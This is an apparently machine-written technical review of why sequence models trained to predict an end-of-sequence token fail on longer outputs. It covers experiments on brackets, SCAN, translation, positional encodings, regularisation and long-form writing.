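| Nesting limit | Training lengths | Test lengths | Score with EOS | Score without EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

These are medians of five training runs. Every model was perfect on new strings of the training lengths, so the two versions differed only on longer strings.

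Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, shows the same gap. The strings are generated randomly, so even a perfect model would have a perplexity of about 2.38 with a nesting limit of 4. Both versions came within 0.01 of that at the training lengths. On the long strings, perplexity rose to 2.93 without EOS and to 7.09 with it. The version with EOS did worse than guessing uniformly among the four brackets and EOS, which would give a perplexity of 5. It may have assigned some probability to EOS, which the bracket-closing score doesn't include.

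#### A second clue to length

The models without EOS also scored below 1.0. Newman and colleagues suspected that their data contained another clue to length. Every training string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets became more likely near the maximum length. When they removed a random number of tokens from the end of each training string, the models without EOS scored 1.0 at all three nesting limits.

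This result suggests that learning to predict EOS does harm because it encourages the model to track position, and that other regularities in the data can cause some of the same harm.

#### Data that require counting

The bracket experiment is also an unusually harsh test of EOS prediction. With a nesting limit of 4, all the brackets are closed about once every eight tokens, or roughly ten times before token 88, yet no training string ends at any of those points. To predict EOS well, the model has to track roughly how many tokens have gone by, so a step count is part of the best solution here rather than a shortcut, as it was in the lookup-table task. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that in their training data, strings ended only after a long stretch of symbols, and not whenever the brackets balanced.

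Hewitt and colleagues had used more varied lengths, training LSTMs with an end symbol on strings of 1 to 84 tokens, or 1 to 180 with deeper nesting. On strings up to twice as long as the longest in training, the bracket-closing error stayed below 0.01% in every configuration with the largest training set. Twice the length is a much easier test than ten times, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, an LSTM can learn to predict the end and also close brackets correctly beyond its training lengths.

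### Length manifolds

Newman and colleagues plotted hidden states to find out what had changed inside the networks. Each hidden state in the smallest bracket model is a point in 20 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions shows the states in two dimensions.

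In both versions, the states formed clusters, each corresponding to the brackets open at that moment, and the network's state moved between clusters as it processed a string. In the version with EOS, each cluster was also stretched out, with states from early in the string at one end and states from late in the string at the other. The researchers call these stretched clusters length manifolds.

Beyond the training lengths, the states of the version with EOS gathered at the far tips of the clusters or left them. Newman and colleagues suggest that the network's rules for moving between clusters fail there. A network that has learned to respond to ")" from the middle of a cluster may move to the wrong place when it starts beyond the cluster's edge, and it can then no longer track which brackets are open. That would explain how tracking length could damage the content. The version without EOS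 showed no visible manifolds at the training lengths, and only some on longer strings.

### SCAN and its missing template

The second task is SCAN, whose robot commands combine 13 words. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump around left" means doing this four times, which takes eight actions. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the part of the command they follow. "And" means the two parts it joins are carried out in order, while "after" means the second part is carried out first.

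"Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions. The original length split of Lake and Baroni trains on outputs of up to 22 actions, so its training set excludes every command that combines a verb such as "jump" or "walk" with "around" and "thrice". The grammar produces 3,144 such commands, about 80% of the 3,920 in the test set. A model that fails on this template can score at most 20%, however well it handles length.

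Newman and colleagues added ten cut-offs from 24 to 40 actions so that the template would occur in training. At a cut-off of 24, the template occurs in only eight training commands, one for each combination of four verbs and two directions. At 25 it occurs in 200, and at 26 in 712. Raising the cut-off also shrinks the test set. A cut-off of 36 leaves 384 test commands, which need 40 or 48 actions, and a cut-off of 40 leaves 128, which all need 48.

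They trained a two-layer LSTM without attention and a two-layer Transformer with sine-wave positional encodings. The table gives exact match on the longer outputs, again as the median of five runs. "Active" means the model could end its own output, "blocked" means it learned EOS but could not use it in the test, and "never" means it did not learn EOS.

| Cut-off | LSTM, active | LSTM, blocked | LSTM, never | Transformer, active | Transformer, blocked | Transformer, never |
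|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 26 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 27 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 28 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
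| 33 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

#### Two different failures

The Transformer trained on outputs of at most 36 actions made errors only in length. It got none of the longer commands right when it chose its own ending, but all of them right with EOS blocked. It could write as many as 48 correct actions. Leaving EOS out of training could not improve its accuracy with EOS blocked, which was already perfect.

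For the LSTM at a cut-off of 22, blocking EOS raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.18, while the version that never learned EOS reached 0.61. Both versions saw the same commands and actions, so learning EOS had affected the content. The score of 0.18 is close to the 20% ceiling for a model that cannot handle the missing template.

One published output shows how this can happen. Given "look around left thrice" with EOS blocked, the LSTM trained with EOS wrote the first 16 of the 24 actions correctly, then alternated between looking and jumping, although action 17 is well within the training lengths. The LSTM trained without EOS completed the command. In training, an "around" command with a verb like "look" was repeated at most twice, so after 16 actions the output either ended or went on to another part of the command. This command has no other part, so the LSTM trained with EOS had learned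 to predict EOS there and had no sensible alternative when the researchers blocked it.

Some of the damage did not involve the missing template. In another example, the correct output was eight turn-and-jump pairs followed by four turn-and-run pairs. The LSTM trained with EOS wrote nine turn-and-jump pairs before switching, while the one trained without it switched after eight.

Averaged over all eleven cut-offs, blocking EOS added 19 percentage points to the LSTM's score, and never training on EOS added another 16. For the Transformer, the gains were 67 and 10 points. Stopping was therefore by far the larger problem for the Transformer, while for the LSTM, content errors mattered nearly as much as stopping. At a cut-off of 25, however, the Transformer did slightly better with EOS training than without it.

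#### Models that escape the damage

Lake and Baroni's small GRU learned EOS on the original split, yet with EOS blocked it reached 60.2%, about the same as the LSTM that never learned EOS. Newman and colleagues suggest that the GRU wasn't damaged because GRUs count less well than LSTMs. But the GRU also had attention, unlike their LSTM. The Transformer, which also has attention, scored 0.53 on the same split with EOS blocked. Attention might therefore protect the content by letting the decoder look back at the command, so it depends less on its own hidden state. An LSTM with attention would help decide between these explanations, but Newman and colleagues didn't train one on SCAN.

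Positional encoding also matters. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) found in *The Devil is in the Detail* that Transformers with relative positional encodings could learn EOS and still score close to 100% at cut-offs of 27 and above, without an oracle.

### Length attractors

The hidden states of the SCAN models showed a different pattern from those of the bracket models. Both versions of the LSTM encoded position, because a model carrying out "thrice" must keep track of how many repetitions it has finished. But the version with EOS also had a cluster of states in which EOS was the most likely token. Once the model entered this cluster, it stayed there, even as the researchers fed in the correct actions one by one. They call such a cluster a length attractor. In the version without EOS, the states at the same points in the same outputs kept moving between clusters for different actions.

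The usual training method may explain this. Each training example ends at EOS, so the network never learns how to continue from a state where EOS is correct. In that state, the loss lowers the scores of all the content tokens together and does little to rank them against each other. If a researcher blocks EOS, the model must select from tokens whose order is largely arbitrary, which is consistent with the repeated and unrelated actions the LSTM produced.

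In one plotted example with a training cut-off of 22, the states for a 48-action output didn't reach the attractor cluster until position 33. Newman and colleagues conclude that the model had some ability to continue past the training lengths, and that the attractor suppressed it. The delay until position 33 also makes a strict cut-off at step 22 unlikely, at least for that example.

### How much two components can show

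On SCAN, the first two principal components explain 29.8% of the variance in the hidden states with EOS and 27.8% without it, so the plots leave out about 70% of the variation. States that seem stuck could still be moving in a direction the plots don't show, and clusters that overlap in the plots could be far apart. The bracket plots capture more of the variance, 67.5% with EOS and 62.3% without it, but still leave out about a third.

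A higher percentage wouldn't be conclusive, because a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer Transformers on a related bracket task and projected the vectors that attention compares onto their main directions. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which still generalised almost perfectly. They studied Transformer attention rather than LSTM states, but the same caution about unfamiliar inputs applies to Newman and colleagues, who also use main directions to explain behaviour outside the training range.

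The experiments provide good evidence that learning EOS caused content errors in these LSTMs. The researchers trained models with and without EOS, kept the architecture and examples the same, and found that the content changed. It is less certain that manifolds and attractors caused the errors, because nobody moved a hidden state back along its manifold, or out of the attractor, to see whether the right tokens returned. *The Devil is in the EOS* attributes the bracket result to an implicit counter that EOS introduces. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the plots don't establish it.

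Research on newer recurrent language models gives some support to the proposed mechanism. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that such models fail on long texts because they reach hidden states that did not occur in training. The models normally start every training text from a state of all zeros. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued the training for 500 steps, starting each text from the final state of another, unrelated text. After this exposure to unfamiliar states, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000, without training on longer texts.

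These models became less accurate past their training length. Documents don't end at that point, so predicting EOS is an unlikely cause. Longer training made the failure worse. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports the same trend in Transformers and attributes it to overfitting to the training length. Together with the trimmed bracket strings, this suggests that EOS is one of several things that can make a network's content depend on familiar lengths.

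### Translation

The third experiment moved to ordinary language. Newman and colleagues took 500,000 sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament and trained models to translate from German into English. They used cut-offs of 10, 15 and 25 tokens, which left about 61,000, 126,000 and 268,000 pairs for training. They also removed the final punctuation mark from each sentence, because it would have told the model where the sentence ended even without EOS. These are the BLEU scores on sentences longer than the cut-off:

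| Cut-off | LSTM, active | LSTM, blocked | LSTM, never | Transformer, active | Transformer, blocked | Transformer, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 4.64 | 5.14 | 1.27 | 4.87 | 4.65 |
| 15 | 7.24 | 11.75 | 12.53 | 5.16 | 10.37 | 11.65 |
| 25 | 16.19 | 20.34 | 20.12 | 13.32 | 17.14 | 17.39 |

Blocking EOS helped in every case. Never training the model on EOS made little further difference. The score rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two, and the largest gain was 1.3 points. Even at lengths seen in training, the two versions differed by up to 0.6 points in either direction, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Newman and colleagues conclude that removing EOS gives no consistent benefit here.

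The researchers suspect that sentences contain subtler signs of length, which both versions learn to use. Strings in the bracket task also had a second clue to length, and the models improved once the researchers removed it by trimming, but the clues in ordinary sentences are much harder to find. Another possible explanation is that the scores were too low to show damage from EOS clearly. At a cut-off of 10, neither version got much above 5 BLEU even with help from the oracle, so most of the errors must have had other causes. The hidden states didn't help decide between these explanations, because their first two components explained only 3% of the variance.

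### Finding an ending without EOS

A model that never learned EOS can't stop on its own, so it needs a length oracle or some other way to determine when the output is complete.

For the bracket task, Newman and colleagues tried a linear probe. A bracket string may end whenever no brackets are open, and in their plots the states for this situation formed a cluster of their own. They trained a simple classifier to take the LSTM's hidden state after each token and predict whether the string could end there. It was perfect at the training lengths for both versions. On strings ten times as long, its accuracy was as follows:

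| Nesting limit | Probe on the model with EOS | Probe on the model without EOS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 88% of the time at a nesting limit of 4, where no brackets are open after about one token in eight, and about 92% and 94% of the time at limits of 6 and 8. If the reported accuracy counts every position equally, the probe did only slightly better than this baseline at a limit of 4. The perfect scores at 6 and 8 are much more impressive. They show that a model trained without EOS tokens still accurately tracked where a string could end, even at ten times the training length.

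The probe finds the places where a sequence may end. A long bracket string has many valid endings, so a complete generator would also need a rule for choosing one. A probe of this kind would be enough for SCAN if it worked, because each command has a single correct ending. But Newman and colleagues saw no equally simple solution in their SCAN or translation models.

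## What prevents or weakens the step-counting rule?

A model that never learns EOS can't end its own output, so most remedies keep EOS and are designed to make the step number harder to obtain or less useful in training. Researchers have usually scored these remedies by exact match or translation quality, so a higher score can come from better stopping, better content or both.

### Removing the absolute index

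Csordás and colleagues argue that the EOS problem in Transformers comes mainly from absolute positional encodings, which give the network its step number directly. They tested this on SCAN, using the same cut-offs as Newman and colleagues. All their models learned EOS and had to end their own outputs.

Their relative version used the Transformer-XL encoding in the decoder, a two-way variant of it in the encoder, and no position information in the attention between the two. They also used three layers instead of two and made the layers narrower, so they trained an absolute version with the same settings for comparison. They tested both encodings again in a Universal Transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer. The table shows exact match on the longer outputs, as the median of five runs:

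| Cut-off | Standard, absolute | Standard, relative | Universal, absolute | Universal, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 26 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 27 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
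| 33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Relative encoding raised the standard model's exact-match score from 0.30 to 1.00 at a cut-off of 27. An output of the wrong length cannot be an exact match, so these models had learned to stop correctly on outputs of up to 48 actions.

At a cut-off of 22, relative encoding raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.20. A model that fails on the "around ... thrice" template, which is missing from training, can score at most about 0.20 there, so relative encoding may have solved the length problem here too. Exact match can't confirm this because it doesn't separate length errors from other errors. Rerunning the relative models with EOS blocked would show how many of the remaining failures were length errors, but Csordás and colleagues report no such test.

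The scores with absolute encoding suggest a soft cut-off on output length. SCAN's long outputs come in only a few lengths, and the training length limits are taken from these. After 27 the next length is 28, but after 33 it is 36, and after 40 it is 48. The models with absolute encoding scored well above zero only where the shortest test outputs were one or two actions longer than the longest training output, and they scored zero where the gap was three or more.

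With relative encoding, a decoder could still work out the step number from the distance back to its first token. But it has to learn to do this, and networks tend to rely less on features that are harder to extract.

Exact match can also improve for reasons other than better stopping. On the string-editing task from *Compositionality decomposed*, Csordás and colleagues raised a Transformer's accuracy on longer examples from 50% to 85% using relative encoding and other changes. In the original experiment, only about 4% of the Transformer's test outputs were correct answers cut short. Unless that count missed many early endings, most of the 35-point gain must have come from better content.

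#### What ordinary validation misses

Csordás and colleagues found that almost all their models, including those that failed on the harder test sets, scored close to 100% on held-out examples similar to the training data. Developers who choose a model by its ordinary validation score would therefore have no reason to prefer the version with relative positional embeddings.

The same problem affects the decision to end training. On COGS, a dataset for turning English sentences into logical formulas, the published Transformer scored 35% on the generalisation test. Its developers had ended training once the ordinary validation score stopped improving. When Csordás and colleagues ran the same code for longer, the score rose to 65%. They recommend a separate validation set of harder examples and a test set that is harder still. For length, that could mean validating on outputs slightly longer than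 the training outputs and testing on much longer ones.

### Randomising the position numbers

Another approach keeps the position numbers but makes them unreliable as a step count. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, gave the tokens of each training example random position numbers in increasing order. A five-token sequence might get the numbers 3, 18, 40, 41 and 77, and different ones the next time. The numbers still give the order of the tokens, but number 41 may belong to the fourth token in one example and the thirtieth in another. A rule that ends the sequence at a fixed position number would therefore fail on the training data.

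The method also exposes the model to high position numbers without long training examples. Ruoss and colleagues report that their models did as well on long sequences as models trained on sequences of that length with earlier methods, and that performance at the training lengths changed little.

Random numbers can introduce a new sign of where the sequence ends, though. Suppose a developer draws a random number from 1 to 100 for each token and assigns them in increasing order. The last token gets 84 on average in a 5-token sequence and 96 in a 20-token sequence, so a high number would indicate that the end is near, whatever the length. When a model writes one token at a time, the developer also can't know in advance how many numbers to draw, and has to assign them some other way.

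Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, extend random position sampling from whole numbers to continuous values. The method works with several common position encodings, including sine-wave and rotary encodings. They report better results on length-generalisation tasks and commonsense reasoning tests.

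#### What the comparisons measure

These results are hard to compare because researchers score them differently. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) lists the metrics used for more than a dozen earlier methods. The list is useful, but Lee's judgements need some caution because he is promoting a competing encoding. Most of the experiments on algorithmic tasks used exact match. Ruoss and colleagues used token accuracy, the share of individual tokens that are correct. Zheng and colleagues (2024), who let the network adapt its position signal to the data, also used token accuracy.

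Token accuracy can make a model look much better than exact match would. Lee reports about 85% token accuracy for the method of Zheng and colleagues at four times the training length. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get a 40-token output completely right only about 0.15% of the time. Guessing gives 50% token accuracy on binary outputs. None of the listed metrics separates length errors from content errors.

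Changes to positional encoding have had mixed effects on exact-match accuracy. Lee reports that Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) found that Transformers with no positional encoding did better on longer inputs than those with absolute or rotary encodings, but that all of them generalised poorly. Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained on additions of up to 40 digits and reached 99% on 100-digit additions by combining a learned relative encoding with index hints, labels that mark each digit's place. With the same hints and rotary encoding, the score fell to 0%. Index hints may help with stopping as well as alignment, since the sum is complete once the model has written the last label. However, they require a task whose parts a developer can number in advance.

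### Joining short examples together

If a model learns to stop at the lengths it has seen, longer training examples should move the limit, and developers can make these by joining short ones. Kondo, Hotate and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence Concatenation Approach to Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a Transformer on 400,000 English-Japanese sentence pairs. They then added another 400,000 examples, each made by joining two random pairs with a separator token, and left out any with fewer than 25 words.

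The BLEU score rose from 23.6 to 29.0 on sentences of more than 70 words, but the test set had only 13 such sentences. The overall score rose only from 26.5 to 26.6, and the score on sentences of up to ten words fell from 22.9 to 21.4.

A second experiment had enough long sentences for a more reliable result. Both models also trained on back-translations, extra pairs that a reverse model makes by translating the Japanese sentences into English. On 1,540 sentences of 101 to 200 words, joining examples raised the score from 20.1 to 22.3. The gain was at most 0.3 points at every shorter length. With more than a million original pairs, joining examples made translations of long sentences worse.

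Kondo and colleagues didn't count early endings, but their examples suggest that some of the improvement came from stopping later. When translating a long sentence that compares Myanmar's economy with those of Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam, the ordinary model stops much too early and leaves out the other three countries, while the model trained on joined sentences includes them. On a short medical sentence, the ordinary model's translation is perfect, but the other model repeats the phrase "especially as a complication". The researchers suspect that learning to write long outputs causes such repetitions.

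Variš and Bojar provide stronger evidence that length itself matters. They took English–Czech pairs from their groups of short sentences and joined them into examples of 51–60 Czech tokens. Models trained on joined sentences of 11–20 or 21–30 tokens did about as well as one trained on real sentences of 51–60 tokens. Models trained on the same short sentences unjoined had produced translations that were too short when given long sentences. The main difference between the joined and unjoined training data was where the examples ended.

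Joining very short sentences worked less well. When each training example joined six sentences of up to ten tokens each, the model fell behind on test sentences of more than 40 tokens. Variš and Bojar suggest that it hadn't learned connections between words more than ten tokens apart. Joining examples can teach a model to write for longer, but not to make long-range connections that the short examples lack.

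#### Why joining helps

Joining examples changes more than their length. In *Data Augmentation by Concatenation for Low-Resource Translation*, Nguyen, Murray and Chiang (2021) tested why it improves translation, using four language pairs with 10,000 to 210,000 training examples each. Joining raised the average BLEU score on their development sets from 27.8 to 28.9. Joining unrelated sentences worked as well as joining related ones, so the benefit didn't come from context.

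Joining sentences might improve the score for three reasons. It shifts the second sentence to later positions, gives attention more irrelevant words to learn to ignore, and mixes short and long sentences in the same training batch. Preventing joined sentences from attending to each other lowered the score by 0.4 points, and removing the mixture of lengths lowered it by 0.2. Removing all three effects together lowered it by 0.9, nearly the whole gain from joining.

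Shifting positions affects the step count most directly, because it weakens the link between an absolute position number and the end of a sentence. By itself, it raised BLEU only slightly, by 0.2 points when sentences were shifted by the distances that joining would produce and by 0.6 when a tenth of them were shifted by random distances of up to 100. On the smallest dataset, random shifts helped most on the longest sentences, where a step-based cut-off would do the most damage. These small gains don't show how much the shifts changed stopping, because Nguyen and colleagues measured only BLEU and most of their test sentences were of familiar length.

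### How long do training sequences have to be?

Joined examples still have a maximum length, so a model trained on them could still learn a later cut-off. Theorists have asked whether some training length is enough to rule out every such cut-off.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study idealised Transformers that can process inputs of any length. Their position vectors repeat after a fixed period, and only the distance to nearby tokens can affect attention in any other way. Earlier work had shown that such models generalise once the training sequences exceed some finite length, but not how long that is. Izzo and colleagues consider two one-layer models that approximately agree on every input of up to $N$ tokens. They prove that the models also approximately agree on all longer inputs if $N$ is of the order of the larger of these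 two terms:

$$2^{p/\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta^7\, V^6 \left(\frac{L\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and $L$ is a measure of the size of the weights. The positions repeat every $\Delta$ tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\tau$ is the range within which distance matters, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Doubling $\Delta$ multiplies the second term by 128, and doubling $V$ multiplies it by 64.

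The proof shows that for every long input there is a short one that each model processes in almost the same way, because the relevant tokens occur in nearly the same proportions. If the models' outputs match on the short input, they must nearly match on the long one.

Repeating positions prevent the simplest kind of cut-off, since no position vector belongs to only one step. A model could still estimate the step number from averages over earlier tokens, as described for Transformers without positional encodings. The averages at steps 100 and 101 are almost equal, so a sharp cut-off there would need large weights. The theorem doesn't exclude such late cut-offs, but larger weights increase the training length it requires.

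C-RASP is a small programming language for counting and comparing tokens that theorists use to describe what Transformers can do. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program, even for programs with only two layers. For a restricted version of C-RASP equivalent to Transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient length can be calculated, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. The paper also proves that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

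Two later papers refine these results. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) bounds the number of training examples as well as their length, and finds that the required length becomes polynomial if the training strings can be written in a compressed form that abbreviates repeated parts. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) covers fixed-precision models with several layers. Its subtitle, "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones", fits the experiments with joined sentences, where the same text was more useful in longer pieces.

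These bounds describe what the training data can rule out, but a network trained by gradient descent may still learn a poor rule. The October paper identifies bounds for gradient-based training as a major task for future work. The theorems also don't treat EOS separately, so they don't estimate how long training outputs must be for a model to learn just when to stop.

### Varying the number of loops

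A related shortcut can arise in looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times before they answer. Longer problems may need more loops because each loop adds computation. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, by Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, examines how the choice of loop count in training affects performance on longer problems. Stopping here means leaving the loop, not producing EOS. After the last loop, the network predicts all the output symbols at once, including an end symbol.

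If a problem of length $n$ always gets $n$ loops in training, the network may come to depend on that exact number. Lee reports that an earlier looped Transformer added binary numbers perfectly with the right number of loops, but that its accuracy fell to zero with more or fewer.

Kuo and colleagues trained on lengths below 20 and tested on lengths from 20 to 60. They compared four ways of choosing the number of loops in training. The first always used 20 loops, the second used $n$, and the third used $n$ plus a random number from −5 to 5. In the fourth, a small additional component learned a stop probability for each loop, which works like $h(t)$ but applies to loops instead of tokens.

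They scored each model twice. The best-loop score counts an answer as correct if any loop count from 1 to $n+2$ gives exactly the right output. The chosen-loop score uses only the count that the model's own rule selects. The table gives both as percentages, with the best-loop score first:

| Task | Always 20 loops | $n$ loops | $n$ loops ± 5 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 34.2 / 17.8 | 22.1 / 14.3 | 30.9 / 29.6 | 45.0 / 39.2 |
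| Brackets | 84.6 / 51.8 | 66.6 / 34.2 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 97.5 / 93.2 |
| Listing distinct symbols | 66.1 / 24.4 | 78.5 / 64.5 | 73.2 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |
| Copying | 62.3 / 33.0 | 68.7 / 43.8 | 55.9 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 41.3 |

With fixed rules, the models often produced the right answer at some loop count but not at the one the rule selected. Random loop counts nearly closed this gap. In copying, they raised the score at the selected loop count from 43.8% to 54.4%, although the score at the best loop count fell from 68.7% to 55.9%. The models had become less sensitive to the exact number of loops but not better at copying overall.

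Random counts also made separate training runs more alike, reducing the standard deviation between them from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points. This reduction didn't require randomness. When Kuo and colleagues trained on all the loop counts in the same range at each update, the standard deviation fell further, to 3.9 points, but the best-loop score was only 27.6%.

The learned rule did best on three tasks and had the lowest best-loop score on copying. Its copying results hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and its best-loop and chosen-loop scores were only 1.9 points apart. But its chosen-loop accuracy was 41.3%, against 54.4% for random counts. A model can therefore stop at a stable point and still give the wrong answer.

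The gap between the two scores reflects more than stopping errors. The best-loop score benefits from many attempts, as does a length oracle that picks the best-scoring cut. The learned rule could use up to 30 loops, but the search at length 20 ended at 22, so it sometimes didn't include the loop count the rule produced. Both scores also require the whole output to be exact, so they don't distinguish a misplaced end symbol from a wrong digit.

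### Regularisation

Regularisation means changing the training procedure so that a network fits its training data less closely. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, an October 2026 paper by Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, tests two standard methods. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them.

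The researchers trained Transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer texts. With weight decay, performance on the longer texts peaked after 12,000–28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 training steps and was 55% higher on a set of recall tasks, but by the end of training the score had dropped to almost half its maximum. Dropout slowed this decline considerably.

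Dropout's position in the network made a large difference. Developers usually apply it before a normalisation step, which rescales the values. Vasylenko and colleagues show that this makes the average input to the next layer differ between training and use, and that applying dropout after normalisation avoids the difference. They trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, further on texts of about 4,000 tokens with dropout in the new position. The model then found a planted piece of information every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. When they used weight decay instead of dropout, it never found the information in texts of 8,000 tokens.

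This lowered the model's score on the wider set of recall tasks at familiar lengths from 83.5% to 74.1%. With a modified form of dropout that also preserves the spread of the values, the score fell only to 77.8%.

These tests measure how well the models predict text and retrieve information from long inputs, but not when they emit EOS. The experiment closest to early stopping tested small Mamba2 models, a type of recurrent network, on copying. Exact match at length 150 was 33.1% with weight decay, 42.7% without it and 68.9% with the modified dropout. The researchers don't say how many of the failed copies ended too soon and how many contained wrong characters.

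The evidence on longer training is also mixed. It improved the COGS results and helped the string-copying networks of Zavoral and colleagues end short outputs correctly, but it did not help those networks continue past the training limit. The effect may depend on whether a test requires new combinations, shorter sequences or longer ones. The evidence on dropout is mixed too. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout severely impaired generalisation to longer additions. Vasylenko and colleagues blame where dropout is usually placed, but they did not repeat the addition experiment.

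### Measuring the stopping decision separately

Two 2026 papers examine stopping separately from content, but neither covers a step-based cut-off. *CD4LM* (2026) studies a diffusion language model that could fill in up to 256 positions at once. Without intervention, 99.8% of its outputs ended within the first 64 tokens. Blocking EOS raised accuracy to 32.7%, and adding a new training method raised it to 54.7%, so early endings explained only part of the failure. When the model wrote in blocks of 32 positions, accuracy was about 77% and blocking EOS made almost no difference, because an early EOS in one block couldn't end the later ones. The early endings probably result more from how diffusion models fill in an answer than from counting steps.

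*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) examines a model whose training data had EOS between documents, but whose developers left that token out of the loss. The model often kept writing after it had given the intended answer, which lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Restoring the loss on EOS, with the same data, architecture and settings, shortened the outputs and recovered much of the lost score. The improvement was greatest on tasks with strict output formats, where extra text does the most harm. Scores on other benchmarks changed little.

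This experiment shows that developers can correct a stopping fault without changing how the model is trained to produce content. However, the outputs in this case were too long, and training lacked the signal that teaches a model to stop. Early stopping is harder to correct because the training data contain no unfinished outputs at the steps where the model needs to learn to continue.

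## Do today's large models stop early for the same reason?

If a model has learned to stop based on output length, its outputs should end near the longest lengths in its training data. The content up to that point should be correct, and the model should often continue correctly when researchers block the end-of-sequence token.

None of the cases below is known to meet all three conditions. Long-form writing comes closest, because researchers changed the maximum output length by changing the training lengths. Short image captions also reflect short training examples, but the captions are complete rather than cut off. Diffusion language models end early because of how developers pad their training examples. Reasoning models often already have a wrong answer when they stop thinking. It is not known why agents wrap up early. Most of the detailed experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and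 newer models have since surpassed them.

### Long-form writing

In 2024, leading chat models could process inputs of more than 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words in one answer. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four open and four proprietary models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. The longest answers from all eight were around 2,000 words. No answer reached the limit on output tokens, so that limit was not the cause. For requests above 10,000 words, the average answer got shorter because the models refused more often.

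Bai and colleagues suspected supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example requests and answers. The model has already processed much longer texts in its earlier training, but the fine-tuning answers are mostly short. To test this, they fine-tuned an open model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples. Each version left out answers above a certain length:

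| Longest answer in training | Share of examples kept | Longest answer the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ by only about 3,400 examples, yet the longest answer doubled. This is good evidence that the length of training answers limits output length. It is weaker evidence for a step counter, because removing long answers also removes most examples of a model fulfilling a request for long text. If the data include requests for long texts that received short answers, the filter keeps them, and the model learns from them to write less than the user asked for.

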